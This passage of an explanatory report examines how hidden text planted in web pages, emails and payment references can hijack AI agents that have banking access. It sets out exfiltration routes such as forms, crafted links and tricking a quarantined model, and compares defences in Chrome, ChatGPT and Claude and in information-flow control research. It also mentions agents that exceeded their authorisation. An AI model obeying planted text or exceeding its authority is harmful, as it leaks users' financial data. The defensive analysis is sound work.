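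Profiles also take time to build and will often be wrong at first. Agents behave differently from people, and a model update can suddenly change the behavior of every agent from one provider. New uses also appear, and agents reading a whole year of records in tax season would probably set off many alarms.

The provider can build a more useful profile of the agent's behavior because it also has the outgoing requests. If a task has involved only the bank, it is suspicious for the agent to contact an unknown site immediately after reading a bank page. Blue41 recommends this kind of monitoring for banks' own assistants.

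Decoy data is another approach to the base-rate problem. The owner plants a false record that nobody has a legitimate reason to use. For example, a company could store a fake password in a file and raise an alarm if anyone tries to log in with it. This causes few false alarms because honest people rarely try the password. Decoys can also work after the data has left, when none of the three observers can follow it.

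Decoys suit some kinds of financial data better than others. A thief has to try a password or card number on a system that somebody can monitor, but he can use a balance or a profit forecast without accessing any such system. A false supplier record could include a phone number that reaches only the company's security team, so a call to it would reveal a fraudster. A decoy file can contain a link that notifies the company when someone opens the file, but a thief who receives only the agent's summary never opens it.

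A bank can't realistically plant false transactions in customers' accounts as decoys to detect theft, because customers would complain and their agents would include the transactions in budgets. Even in a company's files, an agent doing legitimate work may read a decoy while searching for something else and repeat its false figures in a report. Agents will routinely read decoys, so an alarm has to depend on somebody using the decoy outside the company.

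### Evidence of criminal use

Researchers carried out the attacks on agents described so far. In August 2026, Underhill (2026) reported in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* that criminals were developing tools to target AI agents through indirect prompt injection. This suggests that some criminals expect to profit from the method, though developing a tool is not the same as using it to steal a bank customer's data.

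India's national computer emergency team, CERT-In, has described actual losses. The Hacker News' *AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Trigger Unauthorized Payments at Indian Banks and Fintech Firms* (2026) reports CERT-In's November warning that attackers had changed business records or approval arrangements at banks, financial companies and technology suppliers, then let the normal payment process send the money. CERT-In did not say how much they took. It found separately that attackers were using groups of AI agents to search for weaknesses and carry out several parts of a break-in at once. In one campaign, agents cut the time from first entry to final damage from days to a few hours.

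In these cases the agents belonged to the attackers. The warning doesn't mention customers' agents or text planted to mislead them, so it is evidence of AI-assisted crime, not of hijacked agents. The method was similar to hijacking in that the thieves also got legitimate systems to do what they wanted without raising an alert. But the remedies differ. In advice on related attacks, Indian police blamed unpatched software and badly configured servers, which a bank can fix without changing its customers' agents.

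CERT-In has also disclosed that AI agents under research and evaluation exceeded their authorisation and got into other systems. Reuters' *Some U.S. banks tighten AI-agent controls on concern about models escaping safeguards* (2026) describes a similar worry about the agents that banks themselves run. An agent can exceed its authority without an attacker's help, so these reports don't show that criminals are hijacking agents either.

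### How much the silence proves

No bank in these reports has confirmed that an attacker used planted text to steal a customer's financial data through her agent, but such a theft is unlikely to come to light. Copying her data leaves her account unchanged, so she has no missing money to complain about. The bank's log contains a valid session, and the agent's provider may have deleted the conversation.

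The formula for repeated attempts can roughly estimate how many thefts could occur without the public hearing of any. If each theft had a 1% chance of being identified and made public, independently of the others, there would be a 37% chance that the public had heard of none after 100 thefts. After 1,000, the chance would be far below 1%. So even with a low rate of discovery, the lack of public reports makes a very large number of thefts unlikely, though dozens could have occurred. But the chances may not be independent, because if no provider is looking for this kind of theft, a thousand could go unnoticed as easily as ten.

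Security researchers can search public web pages for planted text, so a campaign that relied on thousands of pages would probably attract attention. Attacks that planted text in private inboxes or in the references on people's payments would be harder to discover, because researchers can't search those.

There may also be few thefts to find. Agents with access to bank accounts are new, and the best models resist most planted text. Criminals who can already buy stolen personal data or trick people over the phone have little reason to learn another method. Thefts could become more common as more people connect agents to their accounts, and the first signs might be hard to recognise. A customer whose agent had leaked her balance might learn of it only when a caller claiming to be from her bank quoted the figure, and she would be more likely to suspect the bank than the agent.

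## Limits set by Chrome, ChatGPT and Claude on what an agent may reach

A bank can't control what a customer's agent does on other websites, but the company that makes the agent can. Google designed Chrome to keep the agent on sites related to the task. OpenAI offers a ChatGPT setting that turns off many of the features that could send data out. Anthropic's browser extension, now called Claude in Chrome, asks permission for some sites and uses other models to check what the agent reads and does.

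Suppose Nadia, whose agent leaked her balance in the earlier example, asks an agent to compare her bank fees with offers on the web. The agent has to read her account to find her fees, then visit sites she may never have heard of. An attacker runs one of these sites and has added text to its list of offers telling the agent to send the attacker her balance and recent transactions.

### Chrome: a reviewer that doesn't see the page

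Chrome's agent feature, auto browse, uses Google's Gemini models. One model, the planner, reads web pages and proposes each action. A second, the User Alignment Critic, reviews the action before the browser carries it out. Parker explains that the critic receives only metadata about the action, not the page's unfiltered content, so planted text can't reach it directly. If the action doesn't serve the user's goal, the critic rejects it and the planner must propose another. After repeated failures, the planner can return control to the user.

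The critic also has less information to judge by. If the planner proposes typing Nadia's balance into a form, the critic can't read the page to check whether there is a good reason to enter it. Parker doesn't specify what the metadata includes.

Google's other main limit, Agent Origin Sets, builds on the same-origin policy. For each task, Chrome's design has one set of origins that the agent may only read and another where it may also click and type. A gating function decides which sites proposed by the planner are relevant. Chrome can then keep the agent from seeing content from any other site, including adverts in frames. If Nadia's bank were in the read-only set, a misled agent could read her transactions but not send a message or payment through the bank.

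The first release tracked only the set where the agent could both read and act. *Future Mode Part 2* (Berschadski, 2026) again described limits based on relevance, but didn't say whether Chrome now tracks both sets.

Chrome also has a fixed check that, like ChatGPT's link check, restricts web addresses written by the model to known, public ones.

### The fee comparison in Chrome

Based on Parker's account and Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse*, Nadia's task would go roughly as follows:

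1. Gemini shows her a plan, and she approves it. Google warns that Gemini will choose which sites to use and may share her personal information with them.
2. Chrome asks her before the agent opens her bank's site, provided the bank is on Google's fixed list of sensitive sites. If she isn't logged in, Google Password Manager can log her in with her permission, without giving the model her password.
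3. The agent reads her fees and proposes sites that might have better offers. A variant of the critic checks whether each new site is relevant.
4. The agent opens the attacker's site. A classifier scans the page for planted text while the planner works, and can prevent actions based on text it flags.

If the classifier misses the planted text and the planner follows it, Chrome has other limits, and which one applies depends on how the attacker tries to collect the data. In the earlier example, Nadia's balance left as part of a made-up address, which the fixed address check should block. If the planted text sends the agent to her Gmail account for more information, the relevance check should block access, because her email has nothing to do with bank fees.

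A form on the attacker's site is harder to guard against. The agent is already on that site, and a genuine comparison service might ask for a customer's average balance to work out her fees, so the critic could reasonably approve the action. Chrome may still ask Nadia before submitting the form, but Google says only that Gemini "aims to" ask for confirmation in such cases.

The same limits could hinder her even when there is no attack. She has to approve the plan and the visit to her bank, and the relevance check might reject a small lender with a good offer.

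### How an attacker's site can become relevant

Roesner and Kohlbrenner wrote that it was unclear how Chrome decides which sites are relevant, or how well that decision holds up against malicious input. Google discussed their findings with them, but has answered only part of this criticism in its public descriptions. Parker says the gating functions are never exposed to untrusted web content. But the planner, which proposes the sites, is exposed to it, so planted text could make the planner propose the attacker's site.

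In Nadia's case, the attacker may not need to make a site falsely appear relevant, because a site that lists bank offers is relevant to a search for them. The limit works better for narrow tasks. If she had asked the agent to download an invoice from one supplier, Chrome would be unlikely to let it visit a site about bank accounts.

A company can avoid this weakness by choosing the permitted sites before the agent reads anything, which Claude in Chrome lets administrators do. This works for an accounts department that uses the same five supplier portals every month, but not for Nadia, who wants the agent to find banks she doesn't know about.

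### ChatGPT: Lockdown Mode

OpenAI wrote in *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) that prompt injection, like online scams aimed at people, was unlikely ever to be fully solved. Its automated attacker had found an email that made the Atlas agent send the user's resignation to the CEO when the user had asked for an out-of-office reply.

OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) argues for limiting the damage a misled agent can do. It compares the agent to a customer support worker who can issue refunds. Some customers will lie to get one, so the company caps refunds instead of relying on the worker to recognise every lie. The article also describes an attack on ChatGPT that outside researchers reported in 2025. In testing, the attack worked 50% of the time with one request about the user's emails.

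Lockdown Mode applies this approach by turning features off. When OpenAI launched it in February 2026, it was available only to organisations. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) describes the intended users as a small group, such as executives and security teams at prominent organisations, and says most people don't need it. OpenAI extended it to personal accounts in June, still as an option. According to OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, the current help page, it has these effects:

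- ChatGPT reads stored copies of web pages instead of live ones.
- Agent mode and deep research, which carries out long web searches, are off.
- ChatGPT may not show images in ordinary answers or fetch them from the web.
- Code written in Canvas, ChatGPT's editing workspace, can't use the network.
- ChatGPT can't download files for analysis, though users can still upload their own.

When an agent reads a stored copy of a page, it sends no request to the attacker's server, so the attacker can't collect data from the server's log. The model may still follow the planted text, but it has far fewer ways to send anything out. OpenAI considers guarantees against prompt injection difficult, but it can still offer fixed limits because turning off live browsing doesn't depend on how the model responds to a page.

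Nadia can't make her comparison as planned in this mode because agent mode is off, and so is Finances in ChatGPT, a feature for personal accounts. She could download a statement from her bank, upload it, and ask ChatGPT to compare it with offers in stored pages, but some of those offers might have expired. Text planted in a payment reference or a stored page could also distort the answer, for example by making ChatGPT recommend an expensive account.

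OpenAI's list of restrictions doesn't mention links in ChatGPT's answers, so her balance might still leak through one. If planted text made the model write her balance into a link and she clicked it, her browser could send the data to the attacker, unless one of OpenAI's other protections stopped it.

Nadia can also turn Lockdown Mode off for a single chat. She would be most tempted to do this when she wanted live offers, which is also when the chat would contain both her bank data and the attacker's page.

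Organisations have more choice over the apps ChatGPT can use, and so more opportunities to choose unsafe settings. Lockdown Mode doesn't automatically disable apps in administrator-managed workspaces. OpenAI advises administrators to avoid actions that write data, even in a trusted app, unless they are sure that an attacker can't see the result. The Superhuman attack depended on the attacker having that visibility.

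Lockdown Mode doesn't affect network access in Codex, the OpenAI programming agent that leaked emails in PromptArmor's test. OpenAI also says data could still leave through permitted apps, unforeseen combinations of features or new techniques.

### ChatGPT's checks outside Lockdown Mode

With Lockdown Mode off, ChatGPT relies on narrower protections. Its link check tries to detect web addresses that would send information from the conversation to an outside party. When it finds one, ChatGPT either blocks the request or shows the user the information and asks her to confirm. OpenAI's March article says the check covers page visits and some searches, but doesn't mention text that an agent types into a form.

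ChatGPT's agent also has a Watch Mode for sensitive sites. OpenAI says the agent pauses if the user moves away from the tab, so Nadia would have to watch while it read her bank page. But the theft happens later, on a site that looks like an ordinary list of offers, which Watch Mode may not treat as sensitive.

### Claude in Chrome: from a ban to a permission

eWeek's *Claude-for-Chrome Pilot* reported that Anthropic blocked financial sites altogether when it first tested its extension with users in 2025. Anthropic's help pages now contradict each other. *Use Claude in Chrome safely* says that Claude asks for permission before accessing financial sites, and lists adult content and known pirated content as blocked. *Claude in Chrome troubleshooting* still lists banks, investment platforms and cryptocurrency exchanges among the categories blocked by default. The troubleshooting page may be out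 of date, but a customer who relied on it could believe that Claude was blocked from her bank's site when she could grant it access with one click.

On its safety page, Anthropic strongly advises against using the extension to manage financial accounts, even if the extension has permission to open a bank's site. Anthropic suggests using a separate browser profile that isn't logged in to the user's bank.

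Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* describes three modes. In manual mode, depending on the version, Claude either asks before each action or first shows a plan listing the sites it would use. In automatic mode, the default in the newer version, a safety check reviews each action and Claude asks the user only when needed. In the third mode, Claude acts without asking for approval and without an automatic check.

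The automatic mode compares the agent's actions with the user's request, as Chrome's critic does. Anthropic's check can also use the latest screenshot, so it may be able to tell what information a form requires, which Chrome's critic can't. But the screenshot could contain text that an attacker planted to mislead the check. Before this stage, separate classifiers called probes scan what Claude reads. Anthropic says that when a probe detects a likely attack, the system warns Claude to treat the content with suspicion.

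For the fee comparison, Claude would ask Nadia before opening her bank's site. It might also ask before opening each competing bank's site, since those are financial sites too. Nadia would probably approve the attacker's site as readily as the others, because she asked for offers and has no reason to suspect it.

If Claude then followed the planted text, the action check could block it from sending Nadia's balance. Anthropic also requires explicit permission before Claude enters potentially sensitive information into a website, even one the user has told it always to allow. That requirement would protect Nadia only if the system classified her balance as sensitive. In the simulated banking experiment, models disclosed balances much more often than passwords.

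Claude might also do only part of what Nadia wants, listing the fees but refusing to recommend an account, because Anthropic's guide forbids it to provide financial advice. The guide also prohibits completing instructions from emails or web content. No simple rule in the software can enforce that, because the model has to distinguish a stranger's instructions on a page from information the user needs.

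### Fixed rules and judgement

Each product combines fixed rules with a model's judgement. In the table, "fixed" means that the wording of a web page shouldn't change the result.

| Product | Mainly fixed | Depends on a model |
|---|---|---|
| Chrome | Asking before listed sensitive sites, checking addresses the model writes, and keeping stored passwords from the model | Choosing relevant sites, reviewing actions, and detecting planted text |
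| ChatGPT in Lockdown Mode | Turning off live browsing, agent mode and other network features | Answering correctly despite planted text |
| Claude in Chrome | Organisations' lists of permitted and blocked sites | Detecting planted text and checking actions against the request |

Fixed rules can also fail when they miss a site. Anthropic acknowledges that it has probably not identified every site in its blocked categories, and Google's list of sensitive sites could omit a small credit union. But an attacker cannot change which sites are covered by writing text on a page, and the company can add a missing site.

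Chrome's origin sets fall between the two columns because a model helps choose the sites, but the browser can then enforce the choice. If the gating function correctly leaves out Gmail, planted text can't make the browser open it. But the browser will also allow the attacker's site if the gating function wrongly includes it.

### What the published tests show

Google tests Chrome with an automated system that builds hostile websites, and it offers up to $20,000 to researchers who break the agent's security boundaries. Neither Parker nor Berschadski gives an attack success rate, and OpenAI's articles on Lockdown Mode don't either. For Lockdown Mode, it would be more useful to search for ways that data can still get out.

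Anthropic has published the most figures, and they show that good results can quickly go out of date. In November 2025, Anthropic gave an automated attacker 100 attempts in each test environment. The attack success rate against Claude Opus 4.5 was 8.0% without safeguards, 7.6% with the older safeguards and 1.4% with improved ones. Anthropic said even a 1% rate was a meaningful risk.

By August 2026, Anthropic was testing with stronger attacks written by professional testers. The best safeguards from November 2025 had stopped most of the older attacks, but they lowered the new attacks' success rate against the same model only from 17.6% to 16.7%. The two tests aren't directly comparable, because Anthropic had also changed the model's settings and the scoring. Anthropic has since retrained its probes and added the action check, and together they stopped nearly all the attacks in the August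 test.

According to the current safety page, a combination of attack techniques already known to work succeeded less than 0.08% of the time against Opus 4.8 with safeguards. Zenity's *Claude in Chrome* describes an attack by outside researchers in which text planted in an email led to account takeovers on several platforms.

### What is left to the user

These products mostly prompt the user before the agent opens a site or carries out an action. When Chrome asks Nadia whether the agent may open her bank's site, nothing has gone wrong yet, and she has to agree to get the comparison. The danger comes later, when the agent is about to send her balance to another site. ChatGPT's link check comes closest to a useful prompt at that point because it can show the information the agent would send, much as the later warning in Claude for Excel showed the full formula.

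Google calls monitoring the most important way for users to protect themselves, and holds them responsible for what Gemini does during a task. But subscribers to its most expensive plan can request up to 200 multi-step tasks a day. Nobody can watch that many closely, and people delegate such tasks largely so that they don't have to watch them. Willison objected to Atlas's logged-in mode on the same grounds that he had objected to Anthropic's advice for Cowork users, but he praised Atlas's logged-out mode.

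Nadia could do most of her comparison that way. She could look up her fees herself, which might take a few minutes, and give only those figures to an agent that isn't logged in to anything. The agent could then search any number of unfamiliar sites, and the attacker's page could get the fees she typed in but not her balance or transactions.

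## Rules that follow the data from source to recipient

Nadia can protect her balance from an unfamiliar website by never giving the balance to the agent that visits the site. But many useful jobs, such as sending a statement to an accountant or paying an invoice, require both private data and outside text. Information-flow control lets one agent handle both. The software labels each piece of data with where it came from and who may receive it, and ordinary code checks the labels before any of the agent's tools run. The code doesn't judge whether a text looks malicious, so an attacker can't get past the check by rewording the text.

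Dorothy Denning published a mathematical model for such labels in 1976. SOPGuard, the browser defence from Wang and colleagues, uses a simple version in which the label is a website's origin.

### How labels combine

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) uses two kinds of label. An integrity label marks data as untrusted if an outsider could have written any of it, and as trusted otherwise. A confidentiality label lists the people who may read the data.

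When an agent combines data, the result gets the stricter label of each kind. Anything derived partly from untrusted data is untrusted, and only people who may read all the ingredients may read the result. Suppose Nadia and her accountant may read her tax return, while Nadia and her husband may read their bank statement. Only Nadia may read a summary of both:

{Nadia, accountant} ∩ {Nadia, husband} = {Nadia}

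The software bases a summary's restrictions on what it gave the model to read, not on the summary's wording. A two-sentence summary of a confidential forecast therefore keeps the forecast's restrictions. A data-loss-prevention tool would often miss such a summary.

The software then applies two rules. The trusted-action rule allows a tool to run only if the decision to use it, and any detail that matters, came from trusted data. The permitted-recipient rule allows data to go out only if every recipient may read it. In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), a tool can send data out if either rule is satisfied. A user can then send her own private document to anyone she names, but planted text can't make the agent send it to someone who isn't allowed to read it.

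### CaMeL: a plan made before the agent reads anything

Once a language model has read one untrusted email, everything it writes afterwards counts as untrusted, including its decision to use a tool. An ordinary agent under the trusted-action rule could do very little after opening an inbox. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues developed at Google DeepMind in 2025, avoids this by dividing the work between two models. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains how it works:

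1. A planning model receives only the user's request. It writes a short program in a restricted version of the programming language Python, setting out the steps of the task.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. When a step fetches an email or a file, the interpreter stores the contents without showing them to the planning model.
3. If a step requires understanding untrusted text, the interpreter gives that text to a second, quarantined model. This model has no tools. It can only return a value, such as an email address.
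4. The interpreter records where each value came from and who may read it. An address that the quarantined model found in an untrusted email is untrusted too.
5. Before running a tool, the interpreter checks these labels against a policy. If the policy doesn't allow the action, the interpreter can ask the user.

Willison proposed separating the two models in 2023, and Debenedetti and colleagues found a gap in that design. In their example, a user asks the assistant to send Bob a document and says Bob's address is in the meeting notes. Text planted in the notes can't add a step to the plan, but it can make the quarantined model return the attacker's address instead of Bob's. The assistant would then follow the correct plan but send the document to the attacker. CaMeL's labels and policy checks close this gap.

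### One statement, two addresses

Suppose Nadia tells an agent of this kind, "Email my March statement to my accountant." The software treats her address book as trusted because only she can edit it, but treats the statement as untrusted because it contains payment references, which strangers can write.

| Item | Source | Trusted | May read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction to send the statement | Nadia's request | Yes | Nadia |
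| Accountant's address | Nadia's address book | Yes | Nadia |
| March statement | The bank, with payers' text | No | Nadia |
| Address in a payment reference | Whoever made the payment | No | Nadia |

The planning model writes a three-step plan to look up the accountant, fetch the statement and email it. Before the email goes out, the software checks the labels. The accountant isn't on the statement's list of readers, so the email fails the permitted-recipient rule. But it passes the trusted-action rule, because Nadia asked for it and the address came from her own address book, so the software sends it. The untrusted text in the statement does no harm because it is sent only as part of the attachment. Costa and colleagues describe a policy of this type, which requires a trusted recipient but not a trusted message.

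If one of the payment references tells the agent to send the statement to a different address, the plan stays the same, because the planning model never reads the reference. The planted address could become the recipient only if the plan looked for the recipient's address in that reference, for example because Nadia had said that her accountant's new address was in the reference of a refund. The quarantined model might then return the attacker's address, but with an untrusted label. Nadia's email would fail both rules, and the software would refuse to send it. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) works through a similar case, in which the untrusted label follows an address from an email into the recipient field.

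The software would also refuse if the address really were the accountant's. It checks where the address came from, not whose it is.

### FIDES: a planner that can look at the data

CaMeL's planning model has to write the whole program in advance, which is awkward when the right next step depends on what the agent finds. FIDES, built by Costa and colleagues at Microsoft, chooses one step at a time. Like CaMeL, it hides untrusted text from the planner, but the planner can open that text if necessary. Once it does, the software treats the planner's decisions as untrusted and blocks actions that require trust. The agent could read Nadia's payment references and answer her question about them, but couldn't then make a payment.

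The planner can also have a separate model answer a yes-or-no question about the hidden text, such as whether an email asks for a meeting. An attacker may be able to cause a wrong answer but can't fit an instruction into a yes or no, so a policy can let the agent act on the answer while keeping the email hidden.

### An invoice from a new supplier

Suppose Nadia asks her agent to pay an invoice from a new supplier. The account number appears only in the invoice, which came from outside. If the payment tool requires a trusted payee, the software will block the payment whether the invoice is genuine or forged, because the account number is labeled untrusted either way. More detailed labels wouldn't help, because no trusted source shows which account belongs to the supplier.

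Costa and colleagues encountered this problem in AgentDojo's simulated bank, part of the testing framework that Alizadeh and colleagues also used. Many of the banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it. Once FIDES had read the file, its rules blocked payments and changes to the user's details. In 43.8% of the banking tasks, the right actions depended on data that the agent had to look up, compared with 5% of the office tasks.

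A company could keep a list of suppliers whose account details it has already confirmed. FIDES can restrict the separate model's answer to a fixed set of choices, so the model would pick a supplier from the list instead of copying an account number from the invoice. A forged invoice could then at worst make the agent pay the wrong supplier on the list or the wrong amount. This doesn't help with a supplier's first invoice.

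Kolluri and colleagues built an agent called Prudentia that lets the user vouch for a whole document. In their example, the user confirms once that she trusts an email containing ten jobs, and the agent does all ten without asking again. This would suit an accounts clerk who receives a list of forty payments from a colleague. But the user also vouches for any text she can't see, such as the white-on-white instructions in Positive Security's PDF. For a single invoice, approving the specific payment, with the payee and amount on the screen, would be safer.

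Prudentia has no equivalent shortcut for releasing private data. Kolluri and colleagues argue that whether someone should receive the data depends too much on the situation, so the user has to approve each action.

Even careful approval doesn't show that the invoice is genuine, because Nadia may have nothing to compare the account number with. She would have to confirm the account number another way, for example by calling the supplier on a phone number she didn't get from the invoice.

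### ceLLMate: rules supplied by the website

CaMeL and FIDES work best with tools with a clear meaning, such as one that sends an email. A browser agent mostly clicks and types, and a click in the same spot could open a statement on one page and approve a payment on another. *ceLLMate* (Meng, Feng and colleagues, 2025) therefore checks the requests that the browser sends to a website. The website publishes an "agent sitemap" that lists what each type of request does, along with policies that allow, forbid or limit those actions.

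Their examples include Amazon and GitLab, a site for managing software projects, but a bank could do the same. Its sitemap could distinguish between viewing transactions, opening the account overview, adding a payee and making a payment. If Nadia asked for last month's transactions from her bank, the system would work like this:

1. A language model reads her request and chooses the bank's site and the policy for viewing transactions. It doesn't read any web pages, so planted text can't affect its choice.
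2. Nadia confirms the policy.
3. A browser extension checks every request. It allows the transactions page but blocks the account overview and any payment. It also blocks the request to the attacker's server, because the policy doesn't include that site.

This is more precise than Chrome's division of sites into those the agent may only read and those where it may also act. A policy can cap the amount of a purchase and count how often the agent uses the permission, so the agent can't get around a $50 limit by placing two $49 orders.

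In tests on shopping, travel and software sites, each of the three language models chose the right policies for more than 94% of tasks in every category. They were less reliable with details such as spending limits. On shopping tasks that included them, the models got both the policy and the details right 81% to 97% of the time, so the user has to check those details before confirming.

ceLLMate doesn't track where data came from. If Nadia let the agent send email, ceLLMate wouldn't distinguish her accountant's address from the attacker's unless the email provider's policy also restricted recipients. Policies can also list outside domains that a page needs, and the Amazon example includes an advertising domain. The bank would have to examine such entries carefully, since the Google domain on Superhuman's list gave an attacker a way to collect emails.

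ceLLMate gives the agent no access when the request is unclear, so the user also has to name the sites the agent may visit. This requirement rules out Nadia's fee comparison.

### Rules in the operating system

Programs open files and network connections through the kernel, the core of the operating system. Argus, a November 2026 design by Kashyap and colleagues, puts the checks there. An administrator can add Argus to an existing agent on Linux, whereas CaMeL requires developers to rebuild how the agent calls its tools.

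Argus identifies the files and websites that the user named in her request. The agent can read ordinary files freely, but the kernel holds each attempt to send data over the network until Argus has checked it. If a program has read a sensitive file, Argus marks that program and any program it starts. Argus then automatically approves only the sites the user named, and no longer those on the general allowlist. When Argus blocks an action, it stops the program responsible and lets the agent try another way to finish the task.

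By default, Argus mainly treats stores of passwords and keys as sensitive, so a company would have to add its folder of bank statements. If Argus's fixed rules don't settle a case, a language model decides whether the action fits the user's request. That model receives file names and commands that an attacker may have influenced, so it could be misled too.

*Flowsh* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026), a design published the same month, stays closer to information-flow control. It protects the shell, the tool through which an agent runs text commands on a computer. Flowsh uses the kernel to observe which files each command reads, and combines the files' labels. A separate program checks the labels before any network request leaves. The labels stay attached to saved files, so an agent can't remove the restrictions by saving confidential data in one session and sending it in the next.

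Kim and colleagues point out that fetching a public web address is usually harmless unless the address contains confidential data. An ordinary allowlist has to treat both cases the same way, by permitting or forbidding the site. Flowsh can permit the request if the command has handled only public data and hold it if the command has read a confidential file.

### Attacks stopped and tasks lost

*SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a competing defence, reports a new test of CaMeL on AgentDojo. Kashyap and colleagues also tested CaMeL, using their own attacks on agents that run shell commands. The table lists these results alongside those for the other designs.

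| Design | Attacks tested | Attacks that succeeded | Cost in usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, in *SecureClaw* | 629 in AgentDojo | 0 | Completed 29 of 97 ordinary tasks |
| CaMeL, by Kashyap and colleagues | 126 using shell commands | 45.2% | Completed 77.0% of tasks, down from 98.4% |
| FIDES with GPT-4o | AgentDojo | 0 | Completed 52.5% of banking tasks, down from 98.8% |
| ceLLMate | 12 scripted attacks on GitLab | 0 | Lost tasks not measured; browsing 7% to 15% slower |
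| Argus, average of four models | 126 using shell commands | 25.9% | Completed 0.7 percentage points fewer tasks |
| Flowsh | 19 cases | 0 | Completed 7.9 points fewer office-type tasks and 9.7 points fewer programming tasks |

The tests used different models and tasks, so they don't show which design is best. Both tests of CaMeL came from teams with a rival system, and the *SecureClaw* test required adapting CaMeL's code. But *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) also found that CaMeL substantially reduced the number of tasks an agent completed.

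CaMeL failed in 45.2% of the 126 scenarios, although no attack succeeded in the other test. In 15 of the scenarios, the malicious instruction was in the user's own request, which CaMeL treats as trusted by design, but these can't account for most of the failures. Shell commands may have caused others, because CaMeL's policies depend on knowing what a tool will do, and the effects of shell commands are hard to predict before they run.

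The count of zero successful attacks against FIDES also depends on some judgement. AgentDojo's automatic scoring recorded three, but Costa and colleagues checked them by hand and concluded that none was real. The enforced rules were essential to this result. When the researchers switched them off, 21 attacks succeeded, compared with 152 against an ordinary agent.

Much of the loss in usefulness depends on the model. FIDES completed only 6.3% fewer tasks than an ordinary agent when it used OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model than GPT-4o, with the rules switched off. Both models are now old, and a current one would probably handle the hidden data better, but it still couldn't complete a task that the rules forbid.

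Kolluri and colleagues argue that such comparisons are unfair to information-flow control because the unprotected agent usually acts without asking anyone, while many real products ask the user to approve important actions. If the agent can show that an action follows the rules, it doesn't need to ask. Prudentia needed up to 1.9 times fewer approvals than FIDES. Flowsh needed 5.8 times fewer approvals per completed task than a permissive sandbox on office-type tasks, and 22.5 times fewer on programming tasks. Users may also be less likely to approve actions carelessly when they see fewer prompts.

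Of the designs tested for loss of usefulness, Argus lost the least, but it did poorly against some of the attacks most relevant to data theft. With GPT-5.1, it stopped only 20% of the attacks that used search results to make the agent send out information. With Claude Opus 4.7, all the attacks failed, but 91.9% had also failed without Argus. The false alarm rate on harmless runs ranged from zero with those two models to 27.9% with GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai.

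Agents that operate a whole screen are harder to protect in this way. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapted CaMeL to such agents by having the planner prepare for many possible screens in advance. The plans needed about eight times as many tool calls as in AgentDojo, and the agents kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models.

### What the guarantee leaves out

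If the labels and policies are right, information-flow control guarantees that data won't go directly to a forbidden recipient, but not that what reaches a permitted recipient is true. Costa and colleagues give the example of an email that makes the separate model produce an empty summary. Similarly, text in a payment reference could make an agent leave a payment out of the summary it sends to Nadia's accountant. A policy could require every message to contain only trusted data, but then the agent couldn't send summaries of outside emails.

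FIDES also normally applies its rules to tools, not to the agent's answer to the user, so a false security warning like the one in bunq's app could still appear unless the developer extended the checks to answers.

False information can also change which part of its plan an agent follows. Foerster and colleagues put a fake cookie notice in an advert. The agent's plan included closing cookie notices, so it clicked the advert and went to the attacker's site while still following its plan. They had left out data policies because a click has no fixed meaning, so the test was close to a worst case.

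An agent's actions can reveal private data even when its messages don't contain any. Suppose Nadia asks her agent to message her landlord only if she has more than $1,000. The landlord learns something about her balance from whether a message arrives. One yes-or-no answer reveals little, but 14 can distinguish 2^14, or 16,384, possibilities, enough to identify any whole-dollar balance below $10,000. An attacker would need a task that let him observe that many choices, which is much harder than reading a balance from a server log.

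Costa and colleagues call their guarantee explicit secrecy because it covers data the agent sends directly, but not what someone could infer from the order or timing of its actions. They consider preventing those inferences too restrictive to be useful, because it would mean blocking almost any action an outsider could observe after the agent had read private data.

The guarantee also depends on people labelling the data correctly and writing good policies. *SPA* (2026) makes this point about systems with a separate policy for each tool, where one incomplete policy can leave a gap. A bank might mark payment references as untrusted but forget merchant names. Numbers can also be misleading. In one AgentDojo task, the user asked the agent to change her password if it found a suspicious transaction. FIDES trusted the payment amounts, although whoever makes a payment chooses its amount, and the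 agent changed the password because one payment was large.

Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledge that users of CaMeL have to specify and maintain policies. Willison doubts that ordinary people can do this, since he still struggles with similar rules after two decades of working on application security. Websites would write the policies for ceLLMate, but if a site leaves an action out of its sitemap, the agent is no better protected there than it would be without ceLLMate.

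Finally, a user can undo the protection by approving an action that the software has blocked. Users of Claude Code, for instance, approved nearly all its requests. Labels can make a prompt more informative because they record where each value came from. The prompt could show Nadia that her statement is about to go to an address from a stranger's payment reference, giving her a clear reason to refuse. But if she approves every prompt without reading it, the statement will still go to the attacker.

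### From prototypes to products

It is unclear whether any commercial agent uses full information-flow control. Kim and colleagues wrote in November 2026 that programming agents mainly relied on approvals and sandboxes, but some products may work differently. The test results for CaMeL, FIDES, ceLLMate, Argus and Flowsh come from research software, not from agents logged in to customers' bank accounts. Google and Microsoft both sell agents and employ researchers who developed these methods, so the companies could adopt them if they accepted the drawbacks.

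Developers would have to rebuild an agent to use CaMeL, and ceLLMate needs websites to publish sitemaps. Argus runs only on Linux and doesn't cover browser agents, including the one Nadia used.

A bank could start with its own assistant, which has a limited set of tools and uses records whose format the bank already knows. The bank could label as untrusted any field that a payer or merchant can fill in, and stop the assistant from using those fields to choose a payee or create a link. Customers could still ask what a payment was for. The bank also wouldn't have to wait for browser makers or other websites to make changes.
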